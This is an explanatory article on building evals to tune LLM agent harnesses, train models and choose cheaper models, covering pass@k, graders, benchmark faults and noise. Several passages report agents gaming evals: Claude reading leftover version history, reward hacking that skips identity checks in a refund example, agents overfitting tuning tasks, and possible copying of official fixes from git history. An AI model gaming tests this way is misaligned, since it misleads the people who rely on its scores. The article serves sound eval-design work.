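# Evaluation-first improvement of LLM agents: using evals to tune harnesses, train models and route work to cheaper models

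## What agents, harnesses and evals are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works through a task in many steps. It runs commands or calls other software, then uses the results to choose the next step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and search through documents.

A developer who wants a better agent can rewrite the software around the model, train the model further, or give some of the work to a different model, often a cheaper one. Evaluation-first improvement means building a good set of graded test tasks before doing any of this. The developer then uses the same tasks to find where the agent fails, to get feedback for improving it, and to find where a cheaper model is good enough. An agent tuned on a test may get better at the test and at little else, and a good deal of research from 2025 and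 2026 is about the extent to which this happens.

### The agent loop

On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and although it can write out a request to run a command, it can't run the command. The loop that turns it into an agent is short. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
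2. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates either a final reply or a tool call (say, a request to list the files in a folder).
3. If the model generated a tool call, the software executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

One request can set off hundreds of these passes.

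The harness does everything in that list except generate text. In Codex, it supplies the instructions, the tool definitions, a description of which folders the model's commands may write to, and the current working directory. It also manages the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. When a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a paper on having one AI rewrite another's harness, points out that a single decision about what to store or when to retrieve it can change behavior many steps later.

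The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. They determine how likely the model is to produce any given text in response to a prompt. An agent's behavior depends on both the weights and the harness, and the same rule can often be put in either. For example, a shop might let its support agent refund at most $100. A developer can write that limit into the prompt and change it later by editing a line, or have the refund tool reject larger amounts. The model could also be trained to follow the limit, but changing it would then mean training again.

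The meaning of "harness" is not settled. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffold (instructions, tool descriptions and output format) from the harness (the code that runs the loop and stops it). It also records a broader usage, in which an agent is a model plus a harness, and the harness is everything except the model. The broader usage is more convenient here because someone tuning an agent changes prompts and loop code together.

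### One refund, from request to score

An eval is a repeatable test made of tasks, an environment to run them in, and a grader that scores each finished run. A collection of evals is called an eval suite.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a grader for a support agent that has to handle a refund for a frustrated customer. Suppose the customer paid $60 for a lamp that arrived broken. The task consists of this situation plus the criteria for success. The environment is a copy of the shop's database of orders, tickets and refunds, along with the tools that read and change it. A second language model plays the customer. Every attempt has to start from a clean copy of the environment. In some internal evals, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left over from earlier attempts.

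One complete attempt is a rollout, and the recorded steps are its trace. For the lamp, the trace might hold these items:

1. The agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the customer's complaint.
2. A call to `verify_identity` with the customer's email and order number, and the result, a match.
3. A call to `fetch_policy`, and the text of the policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods up to $100.
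4. A call to `process_refund` for $60, and a success code.
5. A call to `send_confirmation`, which also closes the ticket.
6. A closing message telling the customer that the money is on its way.

Then the grader runs. Its main part is a state check, which tests whether the database now contains a resolved ticket and a processed refund. The check doesn't use the agent's closing message, because a model can write that a refund has gone through without ever having called the refund tool, and a grader that read only that message would pass the run.

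Checking only the final state isn't enough, because if the agent had skipped the identity check, the database would show the same resolved ticket and the same refund, possibly paid to a stranger. So Anthropic's example also checks the trace for a call to `verify_identity` and a refund of no more than $100, and it caps the conversation at ten turns. Another language model applies a rubric that includes whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Developers calibrate model graders like this against human experts, who are more reliable but slow and expensive. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. To get one score per rollout, the developer can require every check to pass, or weight the checks and set a threshold.

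Graders can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, the loophole gave the user a better solution than the one the eval was designed to accept. Sierra, the benchmark's developer, has since released τ³-bench, which includes community fixes to existing tasks and adds tests on internal company documents and live voice calls.

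### Scoring a model and a harness together

Let $M$ be a model, $H$ a harness and $x$ a task from some distribution of tasks $\mathcal{X}$. Running the agent on $x$ produces a rollout $\tau$, and the grader gives it a score $r(\tau, x)$, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the average score as

$$J(M,H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X},\ \tau \sim \pi_{M,H}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,]$$

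where $\pi_{M,H}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of rollouts that this model and harness produce on this task. In words: draw a task, run the agent on it, grade the run, and average over many such draws. The average is over rollouts as well as tasks because the same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Note that $J$ takes two arguments. There is no score for the model alone, only for the model inside some harness.

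In practice a developer has $N$ tasks and runs each of them $n$ times. With pass-or-fail grading, the average over all those runs is pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves in a single attempt on average. A related quantity, pass@k, is the share that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. If task $i$ succeeded in $c_i$ of its $n$ rollouts, the chance that $k$ rollouts drawn at random from those $n$ all failed is

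$$q_i = \binom{n-c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This divides the number of ways to pick $k$ failed rollouts by the number of ways to pick any $k$ rollouts. (If there are fewer than $k$ failures, $q_i$ is zero.) The estimate is one minus the average of these chances over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_N}{N}$$ Say a task has four rollouts, two of them successful, and $k$ is 2. There are six possible pairs of rollouts, and only one pair consists of two failures, so the estimate is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

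Chen and colleagues show that calculating the estimate directly from the observed success rate, as in 1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 0.75 for a rate of 0.5, gives results that are too low on average. The formula is curved in the success rate, so overestimates and underestimates of that rate don't cancel out.

Two harnesses can agree on pass@1 and differ a lot on the rest. Here are two invented ones, with two tasks and four rollouts per task:

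| | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass@1 | pass@2 | Both of two attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harness B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Harness A is reliable on one task and hopeless on the other. Harness B can do both tasks, but unreliably.

Which column matters depends on the use. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to making $k$ attempts and letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best one. Their early code-writing model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k is useful when there are tests to pick the best attempt. It is also useful when successful runs will serve as training examples, since, as Kim and colleagues observe, it measures how many tasks have at least one successful run. But an agent can't process a customer's refund three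 times and keep the best result. For customer-facing agents, Anthropic recommends pass^k, shown in the last column, which is the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

### What a developer can change

Tuning the harness means changing $H$ with $M$ fixed. Training uses the graded rollouts to change the weights of $M$. A developer can also replace $M$ with another model, for every task or only for some, usually to save money. The change in $J$ then measures any loss in quality.

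How much can $H$ matter by itself? Lee and colleagues open their paper with the claim that changing the harness around a fixed model can produce a sixfold gap on the same benchmark. The figure comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Mobile*, who gave coding agents 50 feature requests from the iOS app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The agents had to find their way around roughly 500,000 lines of code. Tian and colleagues ran several models inside four harnesses: the commercial Cursor, Codex and Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode. These are some of the results, as the percentage of tasks solved:

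| Model | Cursor | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| GLM-4.6 | – | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | – | 10 | – | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 0 | – | 6 |

The sixfold gap is in the top row, where the agent solved six of 50 tasks (12%) in Cursor and one (2%) in OpenCode. One more success in OpenCode would have halved the ratio, and results can vary by that much between runs, as when three runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 6%, 8% and 6%. A finer measure is the share of the 449 individual tests passed, which for Opus 4.5 was 28.1% in Cursor and 12.0% in OpenCode, a ratio of about 2.3. The tests check the text of the code change without compiling or running the app, so they can detect whether the expected edits are present but not whether the feature works.

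So the "sixfold" figure is based on a handful of solved tasks, and the ratio varies a lot between models. It is 1.5 for GLM-4.6, 3 for Sonnet 4.5, and has no finite value for GPT-5.1, which solved nothing in Codex. For Opus 4.5, the 2.3 from the individual tests is the safer number, and it is still a big effect for software that leaves the model unchanged. GPT-5.1 (bottom row) did best in OpenCode, the harness in which Opus 4.5 did worst. With three solved tasks against one and zero, this may be luck, but it is weak evidence that the best harness depends on the model.

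### Keeping some tasks back

People usually improve an agent against an eval by hill climbing, where they change something, run the eval, keep the change if the score went up, and repeat. After a few dozen rounds, the score on those tasks is no longer a fair estimate of $J$, because some of the changes will have helped only with those particular tasks. Even among twenty equally good harnesses, one will score highest by luck, and that score will overstate how good it is.

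The remedy is to divide the tasks into a search set, a validation set and a held-out set before starting. The person or program writing the next version may study all the scores and traces from the search set to guide the optimization. The developer then uses the validation set to choose among the finished candidates, so a version that merely memorized quirks of the search tasks loses its advantage. But choosing the highest scorer also favors candidates that got lucky on the validation set, so the winner's validation score is again somewhat too high. The developer therefore uses the held-out set only for the final score.

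Kim and colleagues kept all three sets separate in two of their experiments. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, they used 300 questions to guide the search, 300 to select and 300 for the final test. For AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone apps, the numbers were 60, 57 and 168. There are often too few tasks to do this. On three text-classification datasets, they had only 30 to 50 examples each to guide the search and reused them to select the winner, so only the final test set was kept separate.

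A held-out set also stays held out only as long as nobody acts on its results. If a developer sees a disappointing final score, adjusts the harness and tests again on the same tasks, those tasks have become a second validation set.

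## Why build the eval before tuning the harness or training the model

Many developers rewrite prompts or start training runs without an eval, but there are four reasons to build one first. Without an eval, a developer can't tell an improvement from luck. Mistakes in the weights take more work to fix than mistakes in the harness. During training, the model learns to exploit faults in the grader. The eval also remains useful after the developer switches to another model.

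### Telling an improvement from luck

Suppose an agent handles 60% of requests correctly. Its developer tries five requests, rewrites the prompt and tries five more. If the rewrite did nothing, there is still a 37% chance that the second batch goes better than the first. There is about a one-in-six chance that it goes better by two or more requests, which would look like a jump of at least 40 percentage points. With 50 requests in each batch, luck would produce a jump that big less than once in ten thousand tries. (This treats the requests as independent and equally hard.)

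Most real improvements are smaller than 40 points, so 50 tasks won't always be enough. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. It suggests moving to larger and harder evals as the agent matures. However, *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) found that giving existing harness-optimization methods more tasks did not consistently lead to a better final harness.

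An eval also catches changes that fix one problem but break something else. Anthropic describes teams without evals that wait for complaints, reproduce the bug by hand, fix it and hope nothing else broke. It recommends keeping separate suites of capability evals and regression evals. Capability evals start with a low pass rate and give the team something to improve. Regression evals should pass nearly 100% of the time, so a drop means a change broke something. Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task to the regression suite.

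### Mistakes in the harness and mistakes in the weights

A developer can easily undo a rule in a prompt, such as the shop's refund limit. They can also undo something the model learned in training by going back to the old weights, but they would lose everything useful from the same training run.

Training can also be expensive. Brown (2026), in *Modern Post-Training*, estimated that training GLM-5, a large open-weight model, on long coding tasks for 1,000 steps would take three days and cost about $50,000 in hardware rental. Will Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which sells model training. Small models are much cheaper to train, and the sample configuration for Prime Intellect's hosted service uses one with 0.8 billion parameters.

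A developer who switches to a new base model has to train again, but the harness may need work too. So the argument that training is tied to one model while a harness carries over to the next is only half true. *Self-Harness* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own harnesses, starts from the premise that good harness design is model-specific. In its experiments, each agent searched its own traces for failures, proposed small edits, and kept an edit only after regression tests. Pass rates rose for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, including on held-out tasks. A developer can therefore refit a harness to a new model with fairly little effort, but needs an eval to run the regression tests on.

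### What training does with a faulty grader

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a common way to train an agent on an eval. The model attempts a task several times, and training makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely, whether or not those attempts deserved their scores.

Suppose the grader for the broken-lamp refund looks only at the database, so it passes runs that skip the identity check. Runs that include the check sometimes fail because the customer mistyped an order number, so skipping it scores slightly better on average. Training then makes skipping more common, and the score rises even though the shop has started sending refunds to people who didn't place the order.

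The usual name for this is reward hacking. In another talk, *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Brown warns that the reward can keep rising while the model's behavior gets less useful.

Hill climbing on the harness has the same problem. *Better Harness* (Trivedy, 2026), which describes how the agent-software company LangChain tunes its harness, calls agents "famous cheaters" and reports that automated tuning tends to overfit to the tasks it uses. But harness edits are text and code, so people can read them, which they can't do with changes to a model's weights. LangChain's staff review the edits by hand and often find instructions that fit only the tuning tasks.

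However, a team can't find every fault in the grader before training. Brown says some weaknesses show up only once optimization begins, and recommends testing the eval with small training runs. The team trains one model, looks at its tool calls as well as its reward, revises the tasks or the grader, and then repeats the process.

### Keeping the eval when the model changes

Anthropic says that when a stronger model comes out, teams with evals can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. It gives no measurements, and it benefits from quick upgrades because it sells models. The claim is still plausible, since a team can reuse the same tasks and graders with each new model. Brown says a company can also use one task suite to choose between commercial models on quality and price, and later use it for training.

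Evals become outdated as models improve. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's one-shot coding evals didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo had to build a new eval for agents to see them. LangChain regularly removes eval tasks that have become too easy.

### The order that Prime Intellect teaches

Brown and his colleague Florian Brand taught a session on when to train a model. The published notes, *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*, give this order of work:

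1. Read the traces to find out what is failing.
2. Fix the eval and the environment.
3. Improve retrieval (how the system finds relevant documents), the rest of the context, and the harness.
4. Consider training only if software can verify a correct answer automatically and the model scores above 0 and below 100 on the eval.

Step 2 comes early because a low score may come from a problem with the eval. In Brown and Brand's example, allowing five times as much time per task raised a score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 46.3% to 60.97%. They also warn about limits that cut off the model's reasoning and test machines with too little memory.

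Anthropic had a more extreme case with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from the harness, but a team that had started training before fixing the eval would have spent part of its budget training the model to report more decimal places.

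The limits of 0 and 100 follow from how RL works. It compares each attempt's reward $R$ with a baseline $b$, often the average reward over several attempts at the same task, and learns from the difference:

$$A = R - b$$

If every attempt at a task fails, $R$ and $b$ are both 0, so $A$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from that task. $A$ is also 0 if every attempt succeeds. With this baseline, some individual tasks need to have mixed results, which an overall score between 0% and 100% doesn't guarantee. For example, an agent that always solves one task and never solves another scores 50%, but neither task produces a training signal.

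The requirement for automatic checking is less strict than it sounds. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown describes using language models as judges and building tasks backward from a known answer. For example, a model writes a question based on a document, and other models confirm that the document answers it. The agent being trained then has to find the document given only the question.

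Prime Intellect may have a commercial interest in this advice, even though it tells customers to train last and the company charges by the token for hosted training runs. The company expects most customers to train models eventually. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with Brown and his colleague Johannes Hagemann, summarizes their view that every AI company should become a research lab and that the winning applications will use models trained for their own workflows. The environment that a customer fixes in step 2 is also what the hosted service needs for training.

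Hamel Husain, an engineer who teaches a paid course on evals, recommends nearly the same order in *AI Product Engineering Notes*. He hosted Brown and Brand's session, so his recommendation is not independent support.

### When to start

LangChain, Anthropic and engineers at Google all recommend evals, but for somewhat different reasons and at different times.

Trivedy calls evals "training data" for the harness. Each eval task provides evidence about what to change in the harness, much as each training example contributes to a change in a model's weights. In a small test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5, LangChain found that its agent kept asking users for information they had already given. Adding an instruction not to do this fixed the failing tasks. LangChain sells LangSmith, a platform for recording traces and running evals.

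Anthropic argues for building evals early because writing eval tasks makes a team decide what success means. Two engineers can read the same specification and interpret an edge case differently. A team that waits has to reconstruct its success criteria from a live system. Yet Anthropic's own Claude Code began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and users. Evals came later, first for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, built its evals around three demands: don't break things, do what the user asked, and do it well. People graded the results at first, and language models were later used instead, with occasional human checks.

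In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) of Google advise against building a complex eval on day one. They think developers should follow their instincts until the agent can do routine work on its own codebase, and leave evals to the "second phase" of development. They then recommend starting with small behavioral evals that each check one observable action. One example asks for the weather in Mountain View and checks that the agent searched the web instead of answering from memory. A failed behavioral eval shows which action went wrong, whereas a three-point drop on a large benchmark is hard to explain. They still use large benchmarks to check whether the agent can finish whole jobs.

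Behavioral tests are noisy too, so Mullen and Gunderman track pass rates over batches of runs instead of blocking a code change after one failure. The *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, requires developers to label each test as always passing, usually passing or usually failing.

Anthropic and Google disagree mostly about the prototype stage. Both want evals in place before a team starts making many small changes to a working agent, as the evaluation-first view requires. All of this is testimony from experienced engineers, and none of it compares teams that built evals early with similar teams that built them late. It is therefore good evidence that building evals early works for some teams, but weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

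### Late evals and wrong targets

Bolt, which makes an agent for building apps, already had a widely used product when it started on evals. According to Anthropic, it then took three months to build a system that analyzes the generated code, tests the apps with browser agents, and uses language models to judge whether the agent followed instructions. So a company can succeed without early evals. Anthropic argues that evals get harder to build the longer a team waits. That may be so, but by starting late, Bolt had real users and therefore real failures to learn from. Its success doesn't show how often waiting works, though, because teams that waited and failed are unlikely to appear in a list of successful customers.

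A more serious worry is that an early eval may measure the wrong thing. In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no" to writing evaluators before features. They argue that a language model can fail in endless ways and that developers can't predict which ones will matter. They recommend looking at errors first, then writing evals for those errors. They make an exception for constraints the developer already knows.

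This is an objection to writing evals before there is anything to observe. It fits with Brown and Brand's order, which begins with reading traces, and with Anthropic's advice to take tasks from real failures. But the danger remains even when a team starts from traces and real failures. Anthropic warns that if a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, it may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. For its own web-search feature, Anthropic also wrote tasks in which the model should answer from memory, and needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval.

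Working toward the wrong target wastes time. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Willison quotes Husain as saying error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on his projects.

### Improving a harness without labels

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, tested whether an agent's harness can improve without any grades. Companies that run agents collect plenty of traces, but they often lack labels, meaning correct answers or tests for a grader to use. The method, Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO), needs only the old traces and the ability to run the tasks again. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, does all the work:

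1. **Choose tasks.** The model reads the old traces, rates each task's difficulty and describes what made it hard. A selection rule then picks ten tasks that are difficult and unlike one another.
2. **Diagnose failures.** The agent attempts each of the ten tasks three times. It looks for mistakes within each run, such as false assumptions or stopping too early, and for disagreements between runs.
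3. **Write and compare harnesses.** The model uses these diagnoses to write three candidate harnesses and runs each one on the ten tasks. It compares every new run with a run from the original harness, on a scale from −10 to 10. The candidate with the highest average replaces the original, provided that the average is above zero.

The selection rule is a determinantal point process, a way of favoring varied sets. For two tasks with scaled difficulties $r_1$ and $r_2$, and similarity $s$ between their descriptions, it gives the pair the weight

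$$r_1^2\, r_2^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

The weight grows with difficulty and falls to zero when the descriptions are identical. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software-engineering tasks, choosing by difficulty alone or by variety alone worked worse than choosing at random.

Pan and colleagues then graded the new harnesses on held-out tasks, with one attempt per task. They also tested three other label-free methods, which mostly store notes or lessons from past runs:

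| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Original harness | Best of the three other methods | RHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 59 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GAIA-2 (office-style tasks in simulated apps) | 100 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about three standard errors if the two runs count as independent samples, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gains on GAIA-2 (about 1.2 standard errors) and Terminal-Bench 2 (about 0.6, a difference of three tasks) are much less certain.

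Most of the benefit on SWE-Bench Pro seems to come from the diagnosis. When the model wrote a harness directly from the raw traces, the harness scored only 0.60. Having the model choose among the three candidates didn't help on this benchmark, since the harness it chose scored 0.78 and the average candidate scored 0.79.

Pan and colleagues also compared RHO with Meta-Harness, an optimizer by Lee and colleagues that does use grades. Meta-Harness reached 0.62 on SWE-Bench Pro after one round and 0.80 after ten. Pan and colleagues describe the one-round comparison as having a matched budget, but RHO used 103 agent runs and Meta-Harness used 41. Over ten rounds, Meta-Harness used 320 runs, about three times as many as RHO, and solved two more tasks out of 100, a difference that could easily be luck. On this benchmark, at least, most of the gain didn't require grades.

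Some of the 19-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro might come from copying official fixes. The new harness includes an instruction to look for known fixes in places such as "local git history, tags, upstream commits, tests", and the agent worked in a fresh clone of a real repository, which may contain later commits, including the official fix. The experiments on task selection and diagnosis can't rule this out. Anthropic's internal evals had a similar leak through version history. The remedy is to clean up the environment, whether or not the optimizer uses grades.

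RHO also needs much of what goes into an eval. It has to rerun old tasks from a clean start, so it can't be used on irreversible work, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. It uses the model's own preferences instead of a grader during the search, but Pan and colleagues still needed a grader to measure the result. A team without one could have produced the same three harnesses, but it couldn't have distinguished the 19-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro from the three-task difference on Terminal-Bench 2.

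## What makes an eval informative enough to optimize against

Hill climbing keeps whatever raises the score, so it only works if a higher score means a better agent. An eval is high-signal, or informative enough to optimize against, when it passes four tests:

- The tasks resemble the work that the agent will do in practice.
- The grader passes good runs and fails bad ones.
- Real differences between two versions of the agent are bigger than the noise, which is the part of a score that comes from luck.
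- The scores leave headroom, so that a better version can score higher.

Many of the examples come from Terminal-Bench, because researchers often tune harnesses on it and its maintainers publish its faults. Version 2.0, described in *Terminal-Bench*, has 89 tasks inspired by real workflows. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests.

### Where tasks come from

Failures in real use are the most direct source of eval tasks. Anthropic suggests starting with the checks developers already make by hand before each release, then going through the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing the failures that hurt users most. However, users mostly report severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. A trace shows only what the agent did, so someone still has to decide what it should have done.

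Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. For the broken lamp, one expert might accept store credit while another insists on a refund, so the task must state whether store credit passes. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every check, to prove that the task is solvable.

Experts can also write tasks from scratch, but this takes a lot of work. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks and more than 100 credited contributors and reviewers. Domain experts checked whether each task was realistic and whether its instructions matched its tests. The team also ran agents on the tasks, including agents that tried to cheat.

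Adapting a public dataset is cheaper, but its creators usually made it for another purpose. SWE-Bench Pro, on which Pan and colleagues measured their 19-point gain, turns past changes to software repositories into tasks. The agent must make the same change and pass the tests that came with it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. Coding agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

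The tests in a repository are written to check one change, often one that developers settled on after a long discussion, so they can reject a different solution that works or require details that the task description never mentions. Other tests check too little and pass incomplete work. The best models scored 80.3% on these tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass more than a quarter of the broken ones to score that high, and anyone hill climbing on the score would count those passes as progress.

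Public tasks can also leak into training data, and agents can look up the answers online. A team that adapts a public dataset should therefore keep some private tasks as well.

### Faults in the grader

Kim and colleagues found that a grader can rank two models in the wrong order. On HotpotQA questions, exact-match grading accepts only the reference answer. Asked which of two dogs is larger, Qwen3-32B answered "The Siberian Husky is larger than the Cirneco dell'Etna." This was correct but got no credit, because the reference answer was "Siberian Husky". Over 128 attempts per question, exact match ranked Qwen3-32B below Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of its size. Qwen3-32B ranked higher under a second grader, which accepts longer answers if they contain the reference answer and a language model judges them correct.

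AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated phone apps, had a similar problem. Its original grader failed agents that did everything right but also returned an answer nobody asked for. It ranked GPT-OSS-120B below the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B until Kim and colleagues relaxed that rule.

Running more attempts doesn't fix this kind of error, because the grader makes the same mistake every time. A developer who trusted the exact-match scores would have picked the worse model. An AI optimizing the harness could have raised the score just by telling the model to answer in two words.

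Anthropic says that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. One Terminal-Bench task required a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the tests checked only one location. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, had tasks that told agents to reach a stated score but passed only those that exceeded it. As a result, models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

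### Faults in the environment

Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. Nine relied on downloaded software that had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight gave the agent too little time, memory or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, such as a task that asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for Spark SQL. Most of the retested agents improved, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1%. After the repairs, no task remained that every agent failed, which supports Anthropic's advice about 0% pass rates.

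Time limits can matter even more. In *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*, allowing five times as much time raised the score from 46.3% to 60.97%, or about 13 more tasks out of 89.

The shorter time limits may have been reasonable. Terminal-Bench (2025) removed a top score from its leaderboard because the company that submitted it, OpenBlock Labs, had changed the limits. The maintainers compared this to giving one student more time in an exam, and they are right that scores under different limits aren't comparable. But if a limit stops runs that would have succeeded, and real users would have waited, the eval measures speed when the developer wants to know about ability. The maintainers later gave every task eight hours in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the strongest models rarely run out of time.

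Hardware has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task the moment it exceeded its recommended memory, and the loosest had no cap. The score was 6 points higher under the loosest setting than under the strictest.

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing a large set of statistics packages instead of writing the calculation themselves. On SWE-bench, a set of bug reports from real software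 projects, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting the resource cap where crashes are rare but the score is still about the same as under strict limits. It also advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups match.

Anyone tuning a harness should run the old and new versions on identical machines. Otherwise, they may credit the prompt for an improvement that came from a better machine.

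### How much of a score is luck

Even a sound eval gives a slightly different score each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in an eval as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. With pass-or-fail grading, a score $s$ and $N$ tasks, each run once, it is

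$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{89}} \approx 0.052$$

for an agent that solves 60% of 89 tasks. That is 5.2 percentage points. If two agents have independent scores with this error, the difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{5.2^2 + 5.2^2} \approx 7.3$ points. To be distinguishable at the usual 95% level, the scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. So one agent could score 60% and another 70% without any real difference between them.

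The 5.2 points combine two kinds of luck. One is task sampling: another 89 tasks might have been easier. The other is run-to-run noise: the agent might have solved different tasks on another day. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of solving task $i$, the two add up as follows:

$$s(1-s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{task sampling}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}_{\text{run-to-run noise}}$$

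A developer can measure the run-to-run part of the variance by running the same agent twice and counting the tasks whose result changes. The result of task $i$ changes with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so the run-to-run part is half the share of tasks whose result changes. If a quarter of the 89 results change, run-to-run noise accounts for 0.125 of the total of 0.24, and task sampling accounts for the remaining 0.115.

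Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run noise on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran twelve setups ten times each, combining three models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Within a setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, identical reruns of one task scored from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although the software started in the same state each time.

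The variation is so large because a small difference early in a run affects everything after it. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, a model was given the same task twice: to change how the web framework Django splits results into pages. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

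Both runs used a temperature of 0, at which the model should always choose the most likely word, but small numerical differences in how the hardware processes requests still made the runs diverge. Lowering the temperature can also make the agent worse. One model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when Bjarnason and colleagues set its temperature to 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and Brown and Brand list it among the common mistakes in setting up an eval.

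### Repeated runs and paired comparison

Running every task $K$ times and averaging divides the run-to-run part of the variance by $K$ but leaves the part from task sampling unchanged. In the example with 89 tasks, five runs reduce the standard error from 5.2 points to 4.0. Even infinitely many runs would reduce it only to 3.6, so the developer needs more tasks to go lower.

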